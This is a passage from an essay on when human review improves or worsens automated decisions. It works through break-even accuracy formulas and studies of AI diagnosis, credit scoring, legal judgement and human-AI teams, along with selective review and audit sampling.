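With the weaker machine, 100 of her 116 overrides correct a mistake, but with the stronger one only 5 of about 25 do, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. If *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of wrong outputs she corrects and *s* the share of right ones she spoils, her overrides correct as many outputs as they spoil when *c*(1 − *a*) = *sa*, or *a* = *c* ÷ (*c* + *s*). Here that is 0.5 ÷ 0.52, or about 96 percent. To improve on a machine that is right 99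 percent of the time while still correcting half its mistakes, she would have to spoil fewer than about one right output in 200.

The need for an officer depends on the machine's accuracy on the cases she sees. The invented agency's original system is correct for 95 percent of all claimants but only 15 percent of those it flags. An officer who cleared every flag without reading it would leave 1,000 mistakes instead of the system's 5,050. That is a stronger reason to scrap the system than to hire an officer. The excellent system is correct for 99 percent of the people it flags, so an officer has to be much more careful about overriding it.

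The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly stopping a payment does four times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, clearing flags does more good than harm as long as more than one in five of the cleared flags were wrong.

### How well current systems judge

Language models now beat doctors in many tests of diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. Using only the notes from each patient's arrival, o1 gave the right diagnosis, or a very close one, in 65.8 percent of cases, and the physicians did so in 54.4 and 48.1 percent. The gap was smaller at hospital admission, when more information was available, with o1 at 79.7 percent and the physicians at 75.9 and 68.4. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*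 (2026) gives 67 and 55 percent for what appears to be the published version.

Microsoft claims a much larger lead for its system, which simulates a panel of experts working through a case step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the comparison took place in a controlled simulation. Generalists are also an easy standard to beat on such cases, because they would normally refer these patients to a specialist.

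Doctors also have to decide what to do next, and models do worse at that. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, wrote five deliberately difficult cases and listed what a good answer should contain. Three leading models met 80 to 90 percent of the least important criteria but only 32 to 42 percent of the critical ones. Five cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show that an average score can hide failures on the most important criteria.

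General-purpose language models are even worse at predicting who will repay a loan. Researchers measure this by the chance that a model ranks a defaulter as riskier than someone who repaid, so 50 percent is no better than tossing a coin. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model with a simple prompt scored 50.5 percent on loans from the online lender LendingClub, while a standard machine-learning method scored 64.3 percent. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) found a smaller gap among credit card customers, 72 percent against 79. A language model built for credit scoring came within 3.63 percent of the industry's usual method, according to *LendNova* (2026). A bank that replaced its credit score with a chatbot would probably make worse decisions, and even the specialised models often rank borrowers in the wrong order.

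Legal judgement is harder to test because there is often no agreed right answer. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and language models 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were close to people's but varied far less. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment, and precedent strongly affected its decisions. The human judges had also been influenced, at the margins, by how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner says in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* that the model "simply followed the law". Whether that makes the model better or worse than the judges depends on whether sympathy is seen as a source of error or as a form of mercy worth keeping. The break-even formula can't be used until people agree on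 what counts as a mistake.

### People working with AI

Many laws assume that a person and a machine together will decide better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

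The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. The meta-analysis describes one experiment that gave people AI advice of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
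| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, reviewers become less able to spot the machine's mistakes once it outperforms them at the task.

Most of those experiments were done before ChatGPT and similar systems became common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results. The agents found 420 papers. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each step, and few of the experiments had tested the AI alone. But the old and new sets of studies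 hardly overlap, so the similar pattern is good evidence that the problem was not limited to older systems.

Trials with doctors show the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

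Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American generalists cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. The doctors wrote better treatment plans with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. They typically exchanged only about two rounds of messages with the model and left out many of its good suggestions. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the model achieved. Because a treatment plan is a list, a doctor can add a test the model forgot without removing anything it got right, so the rule that a machine must be wrong in more than half of overridden cases does not apply to such additions.

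*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct check of the rule. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI assistant's answers with its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but the reported counts imply that the assistant itself was right 87.5 percent of the time.

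| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors avoided 31 mistakes and made 67 by not accepting the assistant's answer. They reached the right answer in about a third of the cases where the assistant was wrong, and a wrong answer in about a tenth of the cases where it was right. By the formula above, doctors like these would improve on an assistant only if its accuracy were below about 76 percent. However, these doctors had no patient to question, so they lacked the independent information that makes a reviewer most useful.

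Experiments with real patients are rarer. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients that randomly gave clinical officers in Kenya a records system with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with the AI and 2.0 percent without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference favoured the AI but was not statistically significant. The trial found no safety problem, but it did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the clinical officers improved on the AI's performance.

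### What an accuracy figure can hide

Supporters of human review can reply that the machine may be less accurate than it looks. Testers usually compare its outputs with recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong. If a system agrees with the records in 99 percent of cases, but the records are wrong in 5 percent, its true accuracy is between 94 and 96 percent. The reviewer in the first example might then still be useful. A test based on the same records would also count some of her corrections as mistakes. At St George's, a reviewer who invited the women that the program had marked down would have made the results agree less with the selectors' decisions.

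Average accuracy can also hide poor results for a particular group. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claimants have ordinary circumstances, and the machine is right about 99.5 percent of them. The other 50 have unusual circumstances, such as a relative's funeral money in their account, and it is right about only 60 percent of them. Its overall accuracy is 97.5 percent, so the reviewer would add about seven mistakes if she checked everyone. If she checked only the unusual cases, she would correct ten mistakes and introduce fewer than one. The machine may likewise be less accurate for minority groups, because systems often have less data about them.

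Small changes to the facts can also affect a system's output. When Wu and colleagues altered case details that should not have affected the right treatment, every model did worse. A reviewer who knows which details are irrelevant could catch some of these mistakes, but so could testing the system on altered cases before anyone uses it.

### Vigilance and skill

The first example assumed that the reviewer catches half of the mistakes however rare they are, but she will probably catch a smaller share as they become rarer. If her share falls from 50 to 20 percent as she gets used to agreeing, she does more harm than good once the system is more than 91 percent accurate, rather than 96 percent. She may also override fewer right answers. If she stops overriding anything, she has no effect on accuracy, but the agency still pays her and claims that a person checks every case.

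A slower problem is the loss of skill. Bainbridge, whose 1983 argument Green uses, observed that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Operators who take over then face an unusual situation with little recent experience of normal ones. The problem may worsen with each generation of staff. Allegheny County's call workers had learned to judge reports of child abuse before they had a risk score, but a welfare officer who joins after an excellent system is in place may never have worked out for herself whether someone was overpaid.

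The agency can reduce both problems by adding files with known mistakes to the queue and having officers decide some cases every week without seeing the system's output. This costs money and reduces accuracy somewhat, because officers will make mistakes in their practice cases that the system would have avoided. Most experiments are too short to show how quickly skill fades. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their results do not establish what happens to people's skills in the long run.

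### Shared mistakes

A company that tests its own system will not see what happens when its competitors use the same one. In the earlier example, five lenders with a shared score shut out 10 percent of creditworthy applicants, while five less accurate people deciding independently shut out 0.24 percent. To match them, the shared score would have to wrongly reject fewer than one in 400 creditworthy applicants.

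Mediocre reviewers could help a great deal here. If each lender had a reviewer who independently approved half of the people the score wrongly refused, the share wrongly refused by all five would fall from 10 percent to 0.3 percent. In practice it would fall less, because the reviewers' mistakes would partly overlap. Each lender would see only its own wrong refusals halve, so it would have less reason to pay for reviewers than society has to want them. Lenders could also get some variety in their decisions by using different models.

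An agency might use a second AI to check the first, since software doesn't get bored. Wu and colleagues tested this on medical advice. Combinations of models from different companies did better than combinations from a single company, as long as a strong model made the final check. This suggests that different companies' models make partly different mistakes.

But the overlap in mistakes can be large. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined AI systems that judge whether an answer meets a set of criteria. When one system made a mistake on a medical test, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, compared with the 27.5 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. The median verdict of three language models matched 73 of another system's 84 most confident mistakes.

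A second AI is useful if it can consult information the first one did not use, as a person can. A program that looked up payroll records would have helped HMRC more than a second program that read the same travel data. People also share prejudices and rely on the same misleading files, so the agency should compare the errors of its human and AI reviewers before choosing between them.

### Which reasons weaken

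Greater accuracy weakens some reasons for a human much more than others.

| Reason for a human | What happens as accuracy rises |
|---|---|
| Correcting individual mistakes | It weakens, and eventually reviewers may add mistakes |
| Supplying missing facts | It weakens only if the system can get the facts in another way |
| Catching discrimination | Fewer people suffer, but gaps between groups may remain and bad labels may hide them |
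| Noticing that circumstances have changed | It remains, because a test measures accuracy on past cases |
| Preventing many organisations from making the same mistake | It remains until shared mistakes are extremely rare |
| Giving a hearing, showing mercy or taking responsibility | It does not depend on accuracy |

Someone who supports human review only for the first reason in the table should be ready to give up human review when a system is very accurate. A person can also notice changed circumstances without reviewing every case. She can monitor the number of flags and the results of regular tests, and stop the system if either changes suddenly.

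Article 22 of the GDPR has no exception for accurate systems, so an agency that replaces a bad system with an excellent one still needs a contract, a law or consent before the new system can decide alone. This rule is reasonable if its purpose is to protect people's right to a hearing, but harder to defend if its only purpose is to reduce mistakes.

### Sending people only some cases

An agency could have people review only the cases that are uncertain, contested or hard to reverse, and let software decide the rest. This is close to the UK's approach to contested decisions, but in the EU the decisions that nobody reviews would still be solely automated and need an exception under Article 22.

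The break-even point helps to decide which uncertain cases to send to a reviewer. Suppose a system is 99 percent accurate and sends its 50 least certain cases out of 1,000 to the reviewer from the first example. If those 50 include seven of the system's ten mistakes, she corrects three or four of them and wrongly changes about one correct answer, so the agency makes fewer mistakes overall. Review reduces errors as long as at least two of the ten mistakes are among the 50, because the system is then wrong in at least 4 percent of her cases, which is above her break-even point of about 3.8 percent.

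However, a case that is hard for the machine may also be hard for the human reviewer. If she changes 20 percent of the correct answers in the 50 uncertain cases to wrong ones, instead of 2 percent, she adds about five mistakes overall. The agency should therefore use the time it saves on easy cases to give her more evidence, for example by having her call the claimant.

Selective review fails when a system is confident and wrong. Wu and colleagues write that models cannot reliably signal uncertainty, and Robodebt's averaging formula produced no measure of uncertainty. Evidence that looks good can also mislead reviewers. In the dermatology experiment, doctors who had first answered correctly gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases where the assistant was wrong but its sources seemed to support it, compared with 2 of 25 cases where the sources did not. A second AI would be a weak safeguard if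 it repeated the first one's most confident mistakes.

Contested cases are valuable for this reason. A claimant who knows that she never left the country can object even when the system's confidence is high. But many people never object, as the low appeal rates for American health insurance suggest. An agency can partly make up for this by sending some cases to a person based on what is at stake, whatever the system's confidence and even if no one has complained. A reviewer might look at every suspension that would leave a family unable to pay its rent, since repaying the money six months later would not give them their home back.

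The agency also needs to check a random sample of the cases that the system decided confidently and nobody contested. If 0.3 percent of them are wrong, a sample of 1,000 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. The checkers would have to compare the decisions with evidence that the system did not use, such as payslips from the claimants, because otherwise they might confirm its mistakes.
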